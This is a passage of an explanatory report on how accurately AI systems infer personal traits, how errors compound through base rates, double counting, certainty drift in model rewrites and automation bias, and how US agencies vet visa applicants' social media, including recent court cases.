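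On average, participants were comfortable with the inferences (4.0 out of 5) and more curious than upset, though 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. They were uncomfortable with 22 inferences they considered inaccurate and 15 they considered accurate. They had rated far more inferences accurate than inaccurate, so by the published percentages they were uncomfortable with about 65% of the inaccurate inferences and 9% of the accurate ones.

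The accurate but unwelcome inferences included one about legal records related to a participant's gender identity and others about unpublished research. Inferences that felt intrusive but expected had an average comfort rating of 3.2, compared with 1.7 for those that felt both intrusive and surprising.

Comfort also depended heavily on who would use an inference. It averaged 3.8 for the AI company using it to improve future conversations, 2.6 for advertisers and 2.3 for outside tools acting on the person's behalf. When Monteiro and colleagues controlled for the other ratings, accuracy did not significantly predict comfort with any of these uses, but intrusiveness predicted discomfort with all three. Participants were also less willing to let the AI company use inferences about relationships (3.1) than about interests (4.2).

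Accuracy was thus closely related to whether people minded an inference being made, but much less to whether they wanted others to use it. It may still have had an indirect effect, because people tended to find accurate inferences more useful, and finding an inference useful made them more comfortable with the AI company using it. The sample was small and probably missed the people who would object most, since everyone in it had agreed to upload their chats. The participants also didn't risk losing a job or a visa over an inference.

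### Objecting to a correct inference

The Facebook survey found a similar pattern among many more people. Of the users who thought their list of categories was inaccurate, 78% were uncomfortable with Facebook having made it, compared with 48% of those who thought it was accurate. But more than twice as many users thought their list was accurate, so most of the uncomfortable users were people who thought theirs was accurate. The published percentages imply that about 28% of all users were uncomfortable with a list they considered accurate, and about 21% with one they considered inaccurate.

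Some people want control over inferences about them whether or not those inferences are accurate. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (2026), 72% of participants, all EU residents, wanted control over what models associate with their names, although the models had little information about most of them. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, report that for ordinary people GPT-4o reached 60% accuracy on only 11 of 50 features, and that those 11 included gender and hair colour.

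An objection is therefore weak evidence that an inference is wrong. More accurate models would remove some objections but would probably lead to others by correctly inferring things people wanted to keep private.

### Five minutes on an invented social network

A few minutes of social media activity is a thinner signal than a long chat history. For *The Neighborhood* (2026), Yu, Símon and Wilson built an imitation social network where a language model wrote all the other users' posts and replies. They told 262 participants only that this was a trial of a new platform. Participants created a profile and spent at least five minutes posting, commenting, following and liking. The researchers then told them that an AI could profile them from this activity and asked permission to try. GPT-4o wrote 218 reports, each with guesses at the person's gender, age and region of the United States and a paragraph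 about other traits.

The researchers checked two of the guesses against details the recruitment service already held, rather than relying on participants' reactions. GPT-4o guessed gender correctly for 78% of participants and age for 43%. The result for age is poor, although Yu and colleagues call the profiling fairly accurate. If they used the same five age bands as in their pilot test, guessing "27 to 45" for everyone would have been right for roughly half of the participants.

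They also credit likes and follows with a marked improvement over the pilot, in which GPT-4o had read single Reddit posts. The improvement was only two percentage points for each trait, and the two tests covered different people. Participants rated the guesses about region as more accurate than those about age. But some had typed their location into their profile, and the prompt included it, so GPT-4o could repeat what they had written.

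People who did nothing after creating a profile gave ratings that looked like the result of random guessing. Ratings rose slightly with activity (correlation 0.09), which accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Some very active users had liked posts in rapid bursts, perhaps indiscriminately, in which case the extra likes would have given the model no more information about them.

Participants' comments show why ratings are hard to interpret. Some had deliberately put false details in their profiles, so a wrong guess about them might have accurately reflected what the profile said. Others were pleased that the model underestimated their age.

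### Accepting a description that fits anyone

There were no records to check the paragraph about other traits against, and people easily agree with such descriptions. *Heuristic Reasoning in AI* (2024) describes Barnum statements as personality descriptions broad enough for most people to accept as true of themselves. An example would be "You enjoy company but sometimes need time alone." The tendency to find such statements uniquely fitting is called the Barnum effect, or the Forer effect after a 1949 study by Forer, and it is stronger when the description is flattering.

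Flattery can make even baseless predictions more convincing. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), 238 people received invented predictions about how they would invest. The predictions supposedly came from astrology, a personality test and an AI that had analysed their choices in an investment game. The half who received favourable predictions rated them as significantly more valid and more personal than the half who received unfavourable ones. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI's.

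On Chinese social media, some people who use the chatbot DeepSeek for fortune-telling call its readings "scarily" accurate. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) attributes this largely to the Barnum effect and confirmation bias, the habit of noticing what fits one's beliefs. It adds that people are more likely to post about an astonishingly accurate reading than about an inaccurate one.

People can also rate a system as highly accurate when it has made specific mistakes about them. In a small survey for *Social-HUMINT* (2026), people saw profiles that an AI system had compiled from their own social media. They rated its accuracy at 4.4 out of 5 on average, and nobody gave less than 4. Yet 29% reported that the system had collected incorrect data about them.

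A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *k* be the share of people whose label a system really knows, and suppose it labels everyone else at random. If people always accept a true label, and a share *b* of them would accept a random one, the share who accept their label is

*k* + (1 − *k*)*b*.

On Facebook that share was 73%. If a third of people would accept a random political label, *k* is about 60%, and if half would, *k* is 46%. Pew did not measure this acceptance rate, *b*, and a survey can do so only by giving some people a label meant for someone else.

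Making people choose between descriptions is a stricter test than asking whether they agree with one. In *AI and My Values* (2026), Yun, Su and Wang had 20 people in their twenties text a chatbot over several weeks. An AI model then predicted each person's answers to a 57-question survey of values. After going through the results in a two-hour interview, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. But when participants compared a chart based on their own answers with one based on the AI's, without knowing which was which, 15 preferred their own.

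If the charts had seemed equally fitting, 15 or more people would have chosen their own only about 2% of the time. Most participants could therefore tell the difference, and they thought the AI's chart described them less well, even though it drew on an average of about 159 of their messages. The five who preferred the AI's chart may have seen something in it that was missing from the survey, or may just have liked it better. Adding a third chart, made by the AI for a different participant, would help show whether its descriptions were specific to the person or would have suited anyone in the group.

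## How errors grow between an inference and a decision

Most people who disliked a profile in the surveys above could close the page. But when a consulate or an employer uses an inference in a decision, that decision can be wrong far more often than the model's accuracy suggests. The three calculations below show why, using invented numbers rather than estimates for any real system.

### Screening for a rare trait

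Suppose an agency screens 100,000 people, 100 of whom are planning to commit violence. Its system flags 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,900, which makes 90 correct flags and 4,995 false positives. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged people are planning violence, so the system's precision is about 1.8%.

The same steps give a general formula. Let *p* be the base rate, *r* the recall, and *f* the share of people without the trait whom the system flags. Among *N* people there will be *Npr* correct flags and *N*(1 − *p*)*f* false ones. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, and *N* cancels out:

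precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When the trait is rare, precision depends mostly on *f*. Identifying all 100 people who have the trait, instead of 90, would raise precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%, but lowering *f* raises it much more, as the table shows.

| Others wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 90 | about 42,700 | 0.2% |
| 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
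| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.09% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

If scores are bell-shaped, a system that catches 90% of people with a trait and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else has an AUC of 0.98. A more realistic AUC is 0.85, which the 2013 Facebook study reached for political party. A model with that AUC would have to flag about 43% of people without the trait to catch 90% of those with it. If one person in 1,000 has the trait, about one flag in 475 would be correct.

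Accuracy is again a misleading measure, because a system that flagged nobody would be right about 99.9% of the people it screened, while the system that wrongly flags 5% is right about 95%. A better model could lower *f*, but only as far as the information in the data allows.

### Counting the same clue twice

Investigators rarely rely on one clue. Bayes' rule is the correct way to combine several, and it is simplest to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. Each new clue multiplies the odds by how many times more common the clue is among people with the trait than among people without it.

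Suppose the starting odds are 1:99 and two clues each triple them. If the clues are independent, the odds rise to 9:99, a probability of about 8%. If the second clue only repeats the first, the odds rise only to 3:99, or about 3%. The gap grows with more clues. Five independent clues of this strength would give a probability of 71%, while five versions of one clue would still give 3%.

Two clues are independent only if having one doesn't make the other more likely among people with the trait, and the same is true among people without it. Follows, likes and friends' views are rarely independent in this sense. A journalist who covers an extremist movement may follow its leaders, click on their posts and have members among their contacts. An investigator might count these as three signs of sympathy, but all three come from the journalist's job. Platforms add to the overlap by showing people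 posts from accounts they follow and suggesting accounts their friends follow, and so does homophily, people's tendency to befriend others like themselves.

Double counting is a mistake in reasoning, so a better method can remove it. A regression like the one in the 2013 Facebook study analyzes all the clues together, which accounts for their overlap. An official who adds up "five indicators" by eye doesn't correct for that overlap. Verdicts from several chatbots aren't independent either, as the personality tests showed.

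### When every step must be right

A decision about one person often depends on a chain of conclusions. Suppose an agency has a 95% chance of finding the right account. If it has the right account, it has a 90% chance of reading the posts correctly, then a 75% chance of inferring the right belief from them, and finally an 80% chance of matching that belief to the right legal criterion. If all four steps must hold and their errors are independent, the chance that the whole chain holds is

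0.95 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.513.

Each step looks tolerable, but the chain fails about half the time.

If the errors are related, the chain can be right for anywhere between 40% and 75% of people. It is more reliable when the errors fall on the same people, and at best it is as reliable as its weakest step, 75%. For example, an account with a common name and a few ironic posts is hard to attribute, read and interpret, so several errors may fall on one person. The chain is less reliable when the errors fall on different people. Anonymous users may write bluntly but be easy to confuse with somebody else, while people who post under their own names may be easy to identify but guarded. If nobody is affected by more than one error, the failure rates add up to 60% and the chain is right for only 40% of people.

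The 51% is not exactly the chance that the agency's conclusion is true, because an agency with the wrong account can still be right about a person by luck, though this rarely happens when the trait is rare. The 75% for the belief step is also high. If that step were a flag with a precision of 1.8%, as in the first illustration, every step would be correct for about 1.2% of the people flagged.

### How a guess loses its doubt

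These calculations assume that someone keeps track of the probabilities, which often get lost. A model might estimate a 60% chance that the invented user's post about "our brilliant senators" is sarcastic. An analyst writes that the user is "possibly critical of the Senate". A summary of the report leaves out "possibly", and the next system receives a form with a tick beside "hostile to government".

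*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in systems where one AI component passes its output to another. A component can fill in a form the same way whether it rated its answer slightly more likely than the alternatives or almost certain, so the next component receives the same input in both cases. In the paper's tests, models were less overconfident when they also received a signal of the earlier uncertainty.

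Passing on a confidence score only partly solves the problem. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that the score can survive while its link to the claim it described is lost. For example, 95% confidence that an account belongs to an applicant could be mistaken for 95% confidence about the applicant's beliefs. A score also leaves out the alternatives, as *LProp* (2026) points out. Someone who sees only "60%" doesn't learn that the other possibility was sincere praise.

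*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models change the certainty of a text when they rewrite it. Five models paraphrased or simplified single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, or rewrote the scientific ones as news. One radiology report gave chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, but Qwen3-8B's paraphrase presented it as the explanation. Certainty changed in 30% to 49% of outputs on average, depending on the model, and in as many as 75% of the news rewrites. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

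Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five successive ones. Larger models did not reliably do better. An instruction to preserve certainty removed most of the bias towards greater certainty, but about 40% of the scientific rewrites still became more or less certain than the originals.

These rates may not apply to reports about people. When the models processed whole radiology reports, certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of sentences, although Belem and colleagues have not validated that measurement as thoroughly. They suggest that models distort medical text less because the models have no prior knowledge of a particular patient. Models would have no prior knowledge of a particular visa applicant either. But a vetting file may go through several rewrites, and the medical text was where errors accumulated. The measurements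 also come from another model, GPT-5.4-mini, whose judgements matched the consensus of human readers better than a typical reader's did, but the readers agreed only weakly with each other.

Summaries can also leave out the limits of a claim. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. The odds of containing a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for human ones, and most models overgeneralised even when the researchers asked for accuracy. A similar change in a personal file would turn "complained about the police twice in March" into "is hostile to the police". An assistant that stores such a sentence in its memory may keep it even after contrary evidence arrives.

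The wording of a summary can then affect the next system more than the facts do. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) used four older models to write nearly a million summaries of invented résumés, each presented under eight different names. Every summary contained three factual sentences and one that assessed how well the applicant suited the job. Another model then scored the applicant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini's scores for the eight versions of a résumé differed by two points or more in 5% of cases when it read the full résumés, and in 14% when it read only the assessing sentence.

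The full summaries brought the figure back to 6%, so including the facts helped. But 15% of the full summaries still led to differences that large in the tenth of cases where the assessing sentences varied most in how much initiative they credited the applicant with. No group of names consistently gained or lost from the assessing sentence, so an audit comparing group averages could miss the problem.

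### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

In the first illustration, having a human review every flag, the usual proposed remedy, would work only if the reviewers were very accurate. If they kept all 90 correct flags, they would also have to clear 4,905 of the 4,995 false ones, or 98%, for half of the remaining flags to be right. They would never see the ten people the system missed. And if they read only the posts the system read, they would be limited by what those posts can reveal, just as the system was.

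Reviewers may also be influenced by what the system tells them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *First Impressions*, using AI summaries of Amazon reviews. They asked 278 people in the United States to consider buying four products for a friend. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after reading its description, again after reading either an AI summary or a set of customer reviews, and once more after reading the other. The researchers prepared positive and negative versions of each summary, so the one a participant read sometimes contradicted the reviews.

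The summaries moved people's attitudes by an average of 0.64 points in the expected direction. By the published estimates, a negative summary lowered ratings by about 1.5 points when people read it before the reviews, but by only about 0.6 when they read it afterwards. The reviews had a similar influence whether people read them first or second. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes affected them more.

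A reviewer who starts a case with the flag or the summary is reading in the order that gave summaries the most influence. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews, so original posts may correct a bad summary if reviewers read them. But the participants had only four short reviews to read and no backlog of cases.

Britain's Home Office has tried using AI to summarise asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that decision-makers who had a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, with no apparent change in the quality of decisions. None of the decision-makers interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced them, but if they resemble the shoppers, they are poor judges of this. Technical specialists had checked every summary in advance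 and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot could not show whether decision-makers would have caught those errors. Checking would have been slow, because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from.

*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing from a campaign group and a university, describes the tool as now in use. In April 2026 a member of parliament asked how the department keeps inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. The minister's written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), began by citing the principle of a "Human in the Loop" and stating that the tool cannot decide a claim. That principle does not show how often the human notices a mistake.

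Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, suggest how an AI's errors can carry over into people's decisions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six fictitious cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into its advice. About 70% of participants consulted it, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so training and the freedom not to consult it did not fully protect them.

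Experts often resist bad advice too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in tissue samples was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's only 67 times, correcting 29 mistakes and introducing 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%. That is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often experts abandoned a correct judgement when the AI contradicted it.

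*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw contradictory advice from an AI system and could then change their answer. Automation bias was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both, participants were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The study is the best evidence for the usual reply, but rejecting correct advice is also an error. A reviewer who distrusts the system may clear some of the 90 people it flagged correctly.

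Everyone in the experiments with pathologists and at West Point also made their own judgement before seeing the machine's, which probably kept automation bias low. Reviewers who start from a flag see the machine's judgement first.

People may also accept advice selectively. In two experiments on evaluating teachers, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They showed no general automation bias, but they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. A reviewer like this could reject many false flags but accept the ones that fit a prejudice, so errors caused by the models' own stereotypes would be the least likely to be corrected.

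The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for their decisions. A percentage from medicine or shopping therefore cannot show how well a vetting office catches errors.

### What reduces error

Independent evidence helps most. Suppose the agency in the first illustration runs a second check on the 5,085 people it flagged, using a different kind of information, and again catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. About 81 correct flags and 250 false ones would remain, raising precision from 1.8% to 24%, but the agency would now miss 19 of the 100 people instead of 10. If the second check were a similar model reading the same posts, it would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes, and precision might hardly change.

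Running the same model twice is of more limited use, but it gives a simple warning: if the two runs disagree, a human should read the original. Where changing an applicant's name greatly altered the model's sentence assessing them, Nghiem and colleagues found that in 72% to 88% of cases the sentence was also unstable when the model summarised the résumé again under the same name.

A second reviewer adds more if they judge the posts before seeing the flag, the summary or the first reviewer's opinion. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation when they had to decide before seeing it. The agency would also need to include some people the system had not flagged, or the reviewer would know that every case had been flagged. Blind review can prevent anchoring, but two careful readers may still misread the same ironic post.

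Explanations are a less dependable way to reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that they can increase it, but that they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Linking each claim to the exact post behind it, with the date and surrounding conversation, would make checking easier than a paragraph of fluent reasoning would.

Letting people respond to an inference can correct errors that no model could, because they can supply information that the posts do not contain. Someone can explain that a cousin was using the account, or that an editor had assigned them to follow an extremist group. A detail that the agency can check, such as the editor's assignment, is much stronger evidence than a bare denial, which would change the odds little because guilty and innocent people would both deny an accusation. But people can offer such details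 only if they know what the agency has inferred and from which posts. EIN, a British immigration law information service, reports a legal opinion that asylum seekers do not see the output of the Home Office's tools and apparently do not even learn that AI is involved.

Agencies can find out how often they are wrong only by tracking outcomes. An agency could thoroughly investigate a random sample of flagged people, using evidence the system did not use. In the first illustration, about four people in a sample of 200 would have the trait, which would be enough to tell a precision of 2% from one of 50%. Missed cases are much harder to count. Only ten of the 94,915 unflagged people have the trait, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged people would have about a 10% chance of including any of the ten. Successful appeals also reveal mistakes, but only among people who learn why they were refused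 and have the means to object.

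## Government vetting of social media

Since 2019, people applying for a US visa have had to list the social media accounts they used in the previous five years. The rule covers about 14 million applicants for temporary visas each year, as well as people who want to settle in the country. Officials can use what they find on those accounts to refuse or later cancel a visa.

### From the visa form to the file

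In *The Government's Growing Trove of Social Media Data* (2025), the Brennan Center traced what happens to the account names. The centre, a law and policy institute, has sued to stop the government from collecting them, but it bases much of its description on the government's own notices and policies.

In one of the first checks, Department of Homeland Security (DHS) software called the Automated Targeting System searches the account names for "derogatory" information and flags anything that might matter to the State Department's decision. A consular officer then decides whether to grant the visa.

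For a growing list of visas, consular staff must also look at the applicant's online presence themselves. In a June 2025 cable, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told them to examine all of it, not just social media, using search engines and any databases they had. The *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) by UAW, CWA and AFT, three labour unions suing the government over the vetting, quotes this cable and several others. The complaint contains allegations that no court has yet ruled on.

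Monitoring continues after a person arrives. Under its Continuous Immigration Vetting programme, DHS searches again when someone applies for a benefit such as permanent residence, or when new derogatory information about them turns up in a government database. The Automated Targeting System sends any matches to another system, ATLAS, which uses automated rules to assess whether the person is a security risk. The result can contribute to deportation or loss of citizenship. DHS keeps its file on each immigrant, including account names and search results, for 100 years.

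| Step | Who or what does it | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Listing accounts on the form | The applicant | Documented |
| Flagging "derogatory" information | Software | Documented |
| Reviewing the applicant's online presence | Consular staff | Documented, but not which tools they use |
| Granting or refusing the visa | A consular officer | Documented |
| Flagging new information after arrival | Software with set rules | Documented |
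| Reading student visa holders' posts with AI | Software and officials | Reported in the press and alleged in court |
| Recommending and approving the loss of a visa | Analysts and senior officials | Established at a trial |

An automated check can work without AI that interprets language, for example by comparing an account name with a list of known suspects. Public descriptions of the Automated Targeting System and ATLAS don't make clear how far either system analyzes the meaning of posts.

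The main report that the government uses AI to read posts came from the news site Axios in March 2025. Citing senior State Department officials, it described "AI-assisted reviews" of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. The unions also cite a long list of contracts. The State Department and DHS have both had access to Babel X, which its maker advertises for continuous searches of social media. DHS also has licences for ONYX, whose maker promises to "track shifts in sentiment and emotion" in a person's posts.

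A contract shows that an agency can use a tool, but not that the agency has used it to judge anyone's visa. A sales brochure is poor evidence that the tool works. Even if software reliably detected anger in a post, that wouldn't establish whom the author was angry with or whether the words were the author's own.

### Earlier attempts

US officials were trying to automate such judgements well before chatbots became common. In 2017, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of DHS that carries out deportations, asked companies for software to estimate how likely an applicant was to become a "positively contributing member of society". The software was also supposed to predict whether the applicant would commit a crime or terrorist act. In an open letter that November, 54 computer scientists and other experts objected that no computational method could make these predictions reliably.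 ICE dropped the idea in 2018 and planned to hire people for the work instead.

Better software would not have made this plan work, because nobody has a record of who has contributed positively to society. Developers would have had to train the system to predict a proxy instead, such as income or arrests.

DHS began another attempt in 2018, a project called Night Fury. It hired the University of Alabama at Birmingham to work out how to give social media accounts a "risk score" for links to terrorism, according to contract documents released under freedom of information law. DHS ended the project in 2019.

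Reviews inside the government found little evidence that the data was useful. DHS had tried screening the accounts of refugees and other applicants. At the end of 2016, its immigration agency reported that the accounts had yielded no clear links to security concerns, even for applicants whom other checks had identified as possible threats. A few months later, the department's inspector general found that DHS had not set criteria for judging whether the trials worked. Intelligence officials later concluded that the account names collected on visa forms had added little or no value to screening for terrorism, according to documents released through a lawsuit in 2023.

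Some of those failures may have been model errors. Today's language models can read posts in languages that the software of 2016 handled badly, and they can process a whole account at once. But even a better model can't find evidence of a planned attack in the posts of someone who never writes about it. Terrorism is also so rare that most of the people flagged by even an accurate system would be innocent.

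The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that approves new questions on government forms, raised a similar doubt. During Donald Trump's first term, DHS proposed collecting social media account names from people applying for citizenship, permanent residence and other immigration benefits. The office rejected the plan under President Biden, partly because DHS had not adequately shown its "practical utility".

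In February 2026, the office approved a similar plan, which DHS expects to cover about 3.5 million people a year, including US citizens who sponsor relatives. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS agency that decides on these benefits, completed 12,502 social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year. It would have to complete nearly 280 times as many to check everyone who must now list their accounts. Unless USCIS checks only a small share of these people, it will probably have to leave much of the first reading to software.

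### From terrorism to "hostility"

Officials in the second Trump administration also widened what they looked for. The State Department started an initiative called "Catch and Revoke" in a cable of 28 February 2025, which became public a week later. Officials presented the initiative as a way to find foreign students who appeared to support Hamas, the Palestinian group that attacked Israel in October 2023, and cancel their visas.

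On 25 March, Rubio ordered social media checks for some student and exchange visitor applicants. These included applicants who officers had reason to believe had "openly advocated" for a designated terrorist organisation, and all those who had held a student or exchange visa in the United States between October 2023 and August 2024, the period of the campus protests over the war in Gaza. Officers were to look for sympathy with terrorist groups and for a "hostile attitude" towards American culture, government or founding principles.

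The two sides in the unions' lawsuit disagree about what should follow from such a post. The unions understand the cable to mean that it could make an applicant ineligible. The government's reply, the *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) from the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York, quotes the cable as describing posts that "may be indicative of ineligibility" and that give officers a reason to ask about the applicant's credibility and purpose of travel.

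In June, Rubio extended the checks to all student and exchange applicants and told officers to also look for "political activism". According to the unions, he encouraged officers to consider refusing applicants over such posts even when the posts met none of the security grounds listed in the law.

This change made the inference much harder to check. The government publishes a list of terrorist organisations, so officers can at least agree on which groups count, and a post that openly praises one of them states a belief directly. No such list exists for hostility, so two officers could disagree about whether the invented user's post about "our brilliant senators" is hostile and have no record they could use to determine who was right.

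Officials responsible for the decisions seem to have had little guidance. John Armstrong, the State Department's most senior consular official, testified in another case about the meaning of antisemitism, one of the things his staff were looking for. The unions quote him as saying, "I cannot remember a concrete piece of guidance." According to the complaint, he also testified that calling Israel an "apartheid state" could count as support for terrorism.

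Officers may also draw conclusions from private or missing accounts. In a May 2025 pilot for people travelling to Harvard University, the State Department told officers to consider whether a private account, or the lack of any online presence, suggested "evasiveness". The department now instructs applicants for visas covered by social media vetting to make their profiles public. Some people hide posts from officials, but others keep accounts private to avoid an employer or a former partner, and many never post at all. An officer can't tell from an empty page which of these explanations is true.

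### Judging people by their work

In a December 2025 cable, the State Department told consular officers to "thoroughly explore" the work histories of applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies often use to hire foreign specialists. Officers were to check these histories, including LinkedIn profiles, for involvement in fact-checking, content moderation, compliance or online safety. If they found any, they were to "pursue a finding that the applicant is ineligible". The government has acknowledged the cable but never released it. This account comes from *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia relied on a news report of the cable's contents.

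The department's theory was that people in these jobs might be "complicit in" censoring Americans. A line on a profile is weak evidence for that. Someone may have taken a moderation job because it was available, and may have spent their time removing fraud or helping people who had received threats. Even a skilled officer or a good model can't use a profile that says only "trust and safety" to determine whether its owner was complicit.

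In July 2026, Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy behind the cable while the case continues. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment by burdening speech because of its viewpoint. Under his order, officers can still refuse visas for reasons unrelated to protected speech, and the State Department still lists H-1B applicants for a review of their online presence.

That list has kept growing. Bloomberg Law's *State Department Expands Social Media Vetting for Visa Seekers* (2026) reported that religious workers and the fiancés of US citizens would join it on 30 March. By September it also included diplomats' domestic workers and people applying for visas as witnesses or victims. The State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026) added foreign journalists, along with professionals from Canada and Mexico and their families,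 from 1 October.

Journalists are particularly hard to judge from their social media, because much of what they follow and repeat online is for work. A consular officer who knows that an applicant is a reporter can allow for this more easily than software that sees only the account, but still has to separate what the applicant believes from what they cover.

### Misread posts

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian building worker in the West Bank over a Facebook post. He had shared a photograph of himself next to a bulldozer with an Arabic greeting that meant "good morning", which Facebook's software translated into Hebrew as "attack them". The newspaper *Haaretz* reported that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. The police released him after a few hours. Any Arabic speaker could have caught the model's error. Machine translation has improved greatly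 since then, so the case is better evidence of the danger of acting without human review than of how today's software performs.

Human readers can also misread posts in their own language. In January 2012, US border officers at Los Angeles airport refused entry to two British tourists, one of whom had tweeted that he was going to "destroy America". The officers could ask him what he meant, which most screening systems cannot do, but his explanation that it was slang for partying did not change their decision.

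### The students' files

A lawsuit by two academic associations over the arrests of pro-Palestinian students and scholars provides the clearest view of recent US decisions. After a nine-day trial, federal judge William Young described how officials made those decisions in *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* (2025).

An intelligence office within DHS has about 1,000 analysts, who write 25,000 to 30,000 reports a year from public and non-public sources. Another DHS unit sent a letter to the State Department if a report on a student seemed to justify one. Staff there reviewed the letter and advised Armstrong, who could approve revoking the student's visa. Rubio personally decided cases that involved permanent residents or a finding that someone's presence harmed foreign policy.

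People therefore made every decision in this chain, and they started from a questionable list. The trial revealed that the government had looked into more than 5,000 people named on Canary Mission, a website that publishes the identities of people it accuses of hostility to Israel (Good Morning America, 2025). The analysts wrote only 100 to 200 reports on the student protests, so they reported on at most 4% of the people named. But discarding most of the names does not show that the analysts were right about the rest.

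AAUP, the professors' association that brought the case, wrote that many of the proposed deportations relied on Canary Mission's anonymous reports. In January 2026, the court released the files on five students and scholars. According to *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech*, published by AAUP's lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute, the analysts in these cases had repeated Canary Mission's accusations without checking them. If so, an official who treated the website and a DHS report as separate evidence was counting the same accusation twice.

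One of the files concerned Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University. The unions quote the analysts' report as concluding that he "appears to post pro-Palestinian content". After the State Department revoked his visa, a DHS spokesperson described him as "actively spreading Hamas propaganda and promoting antisemitism on social media". This description omitted the word "appears" and the distinction between supporting Palestinians and supporting Hamas. The spokesperson was defending a decision, and the full file may contain more than the quoted line. Although this change didn't require AI, language models make similar changes when they rewrite cautious sentences.

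Some cases went ahead despite doubts inside the State Department. Before the department revoked the visa of Rümeysa Öztürk, a student, one senior official worried that she might be punished although there was no evidence of antisemitism or support for terrorism. Armstrong warned that Mohsen Mahdawi, a permanent resident, might argue that the government was punishing him for protected speech. Immigration agents arrested both. According to the unions, immigration judges later ended both deportation cases because DHS had not proved that it could remove them.

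These cases are weak evidence of how accurate AI is. The government's lawyers point out that no surveillance technology or screening programme identified the three permanent residents in the unions' complaint. The files are better evidence about human review. Several layers of officials examined each case, and they still let through at least one even though a reviewer had noticed that the evidence was missing.

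### What the courts have decided

Young ruled in September 2025 that non-citizens lawfully in the United States have the same freedom of speech as citizens. He found by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require, that Rubio and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had set out to chill the speech of the associations' non-citizen members. In January 2026, he declared the policy unlawful and set it aside.

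His order also shifted the burden of proof. If someone who belonged to either association during the lawsuit challenges a harmful change to their immigration status in a federal district court, the court will presume that the government was retaliating for their speech unless the government proves otherwise, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Restricts Trump Administration's Ability to Deport Noncitizens for Pro-Palestinian Advocacy* explains. For these members, officials can no longer rely on a doubtful reading of someone's posts and leave that person to disprove it.

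The unions' lawsuit is at an earlier stage. The unions claim that DHS and the State Department run a single programme of surveillance and threats aimed at people with disfavoured views. The government denies that such a programme exists and says that different agencies are acting separately, with different technologies and for different purposes. EFF (2026), a digital rights group that represents the unions, announced that Judge Alvin Hellerstein had refused on 1 October to dismiss the case. The ruling allows the case to continue but doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

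One dispute is about how many people's social media the government searches. The unions say all 55 million visa holders now face continuous vetting that includes a search of their social media. The government's lawyers accept that press reports describe continuous vetting of all visa holders, but they deny that this includes everyone's social media accounts. They add that the State Department would have had little need to announce checks on H-1B applicants in December 2025 if it had been searching everyone's accounts since August. That argument is reasonable, but checking applicants is a different task from monitoring people who already have visas.

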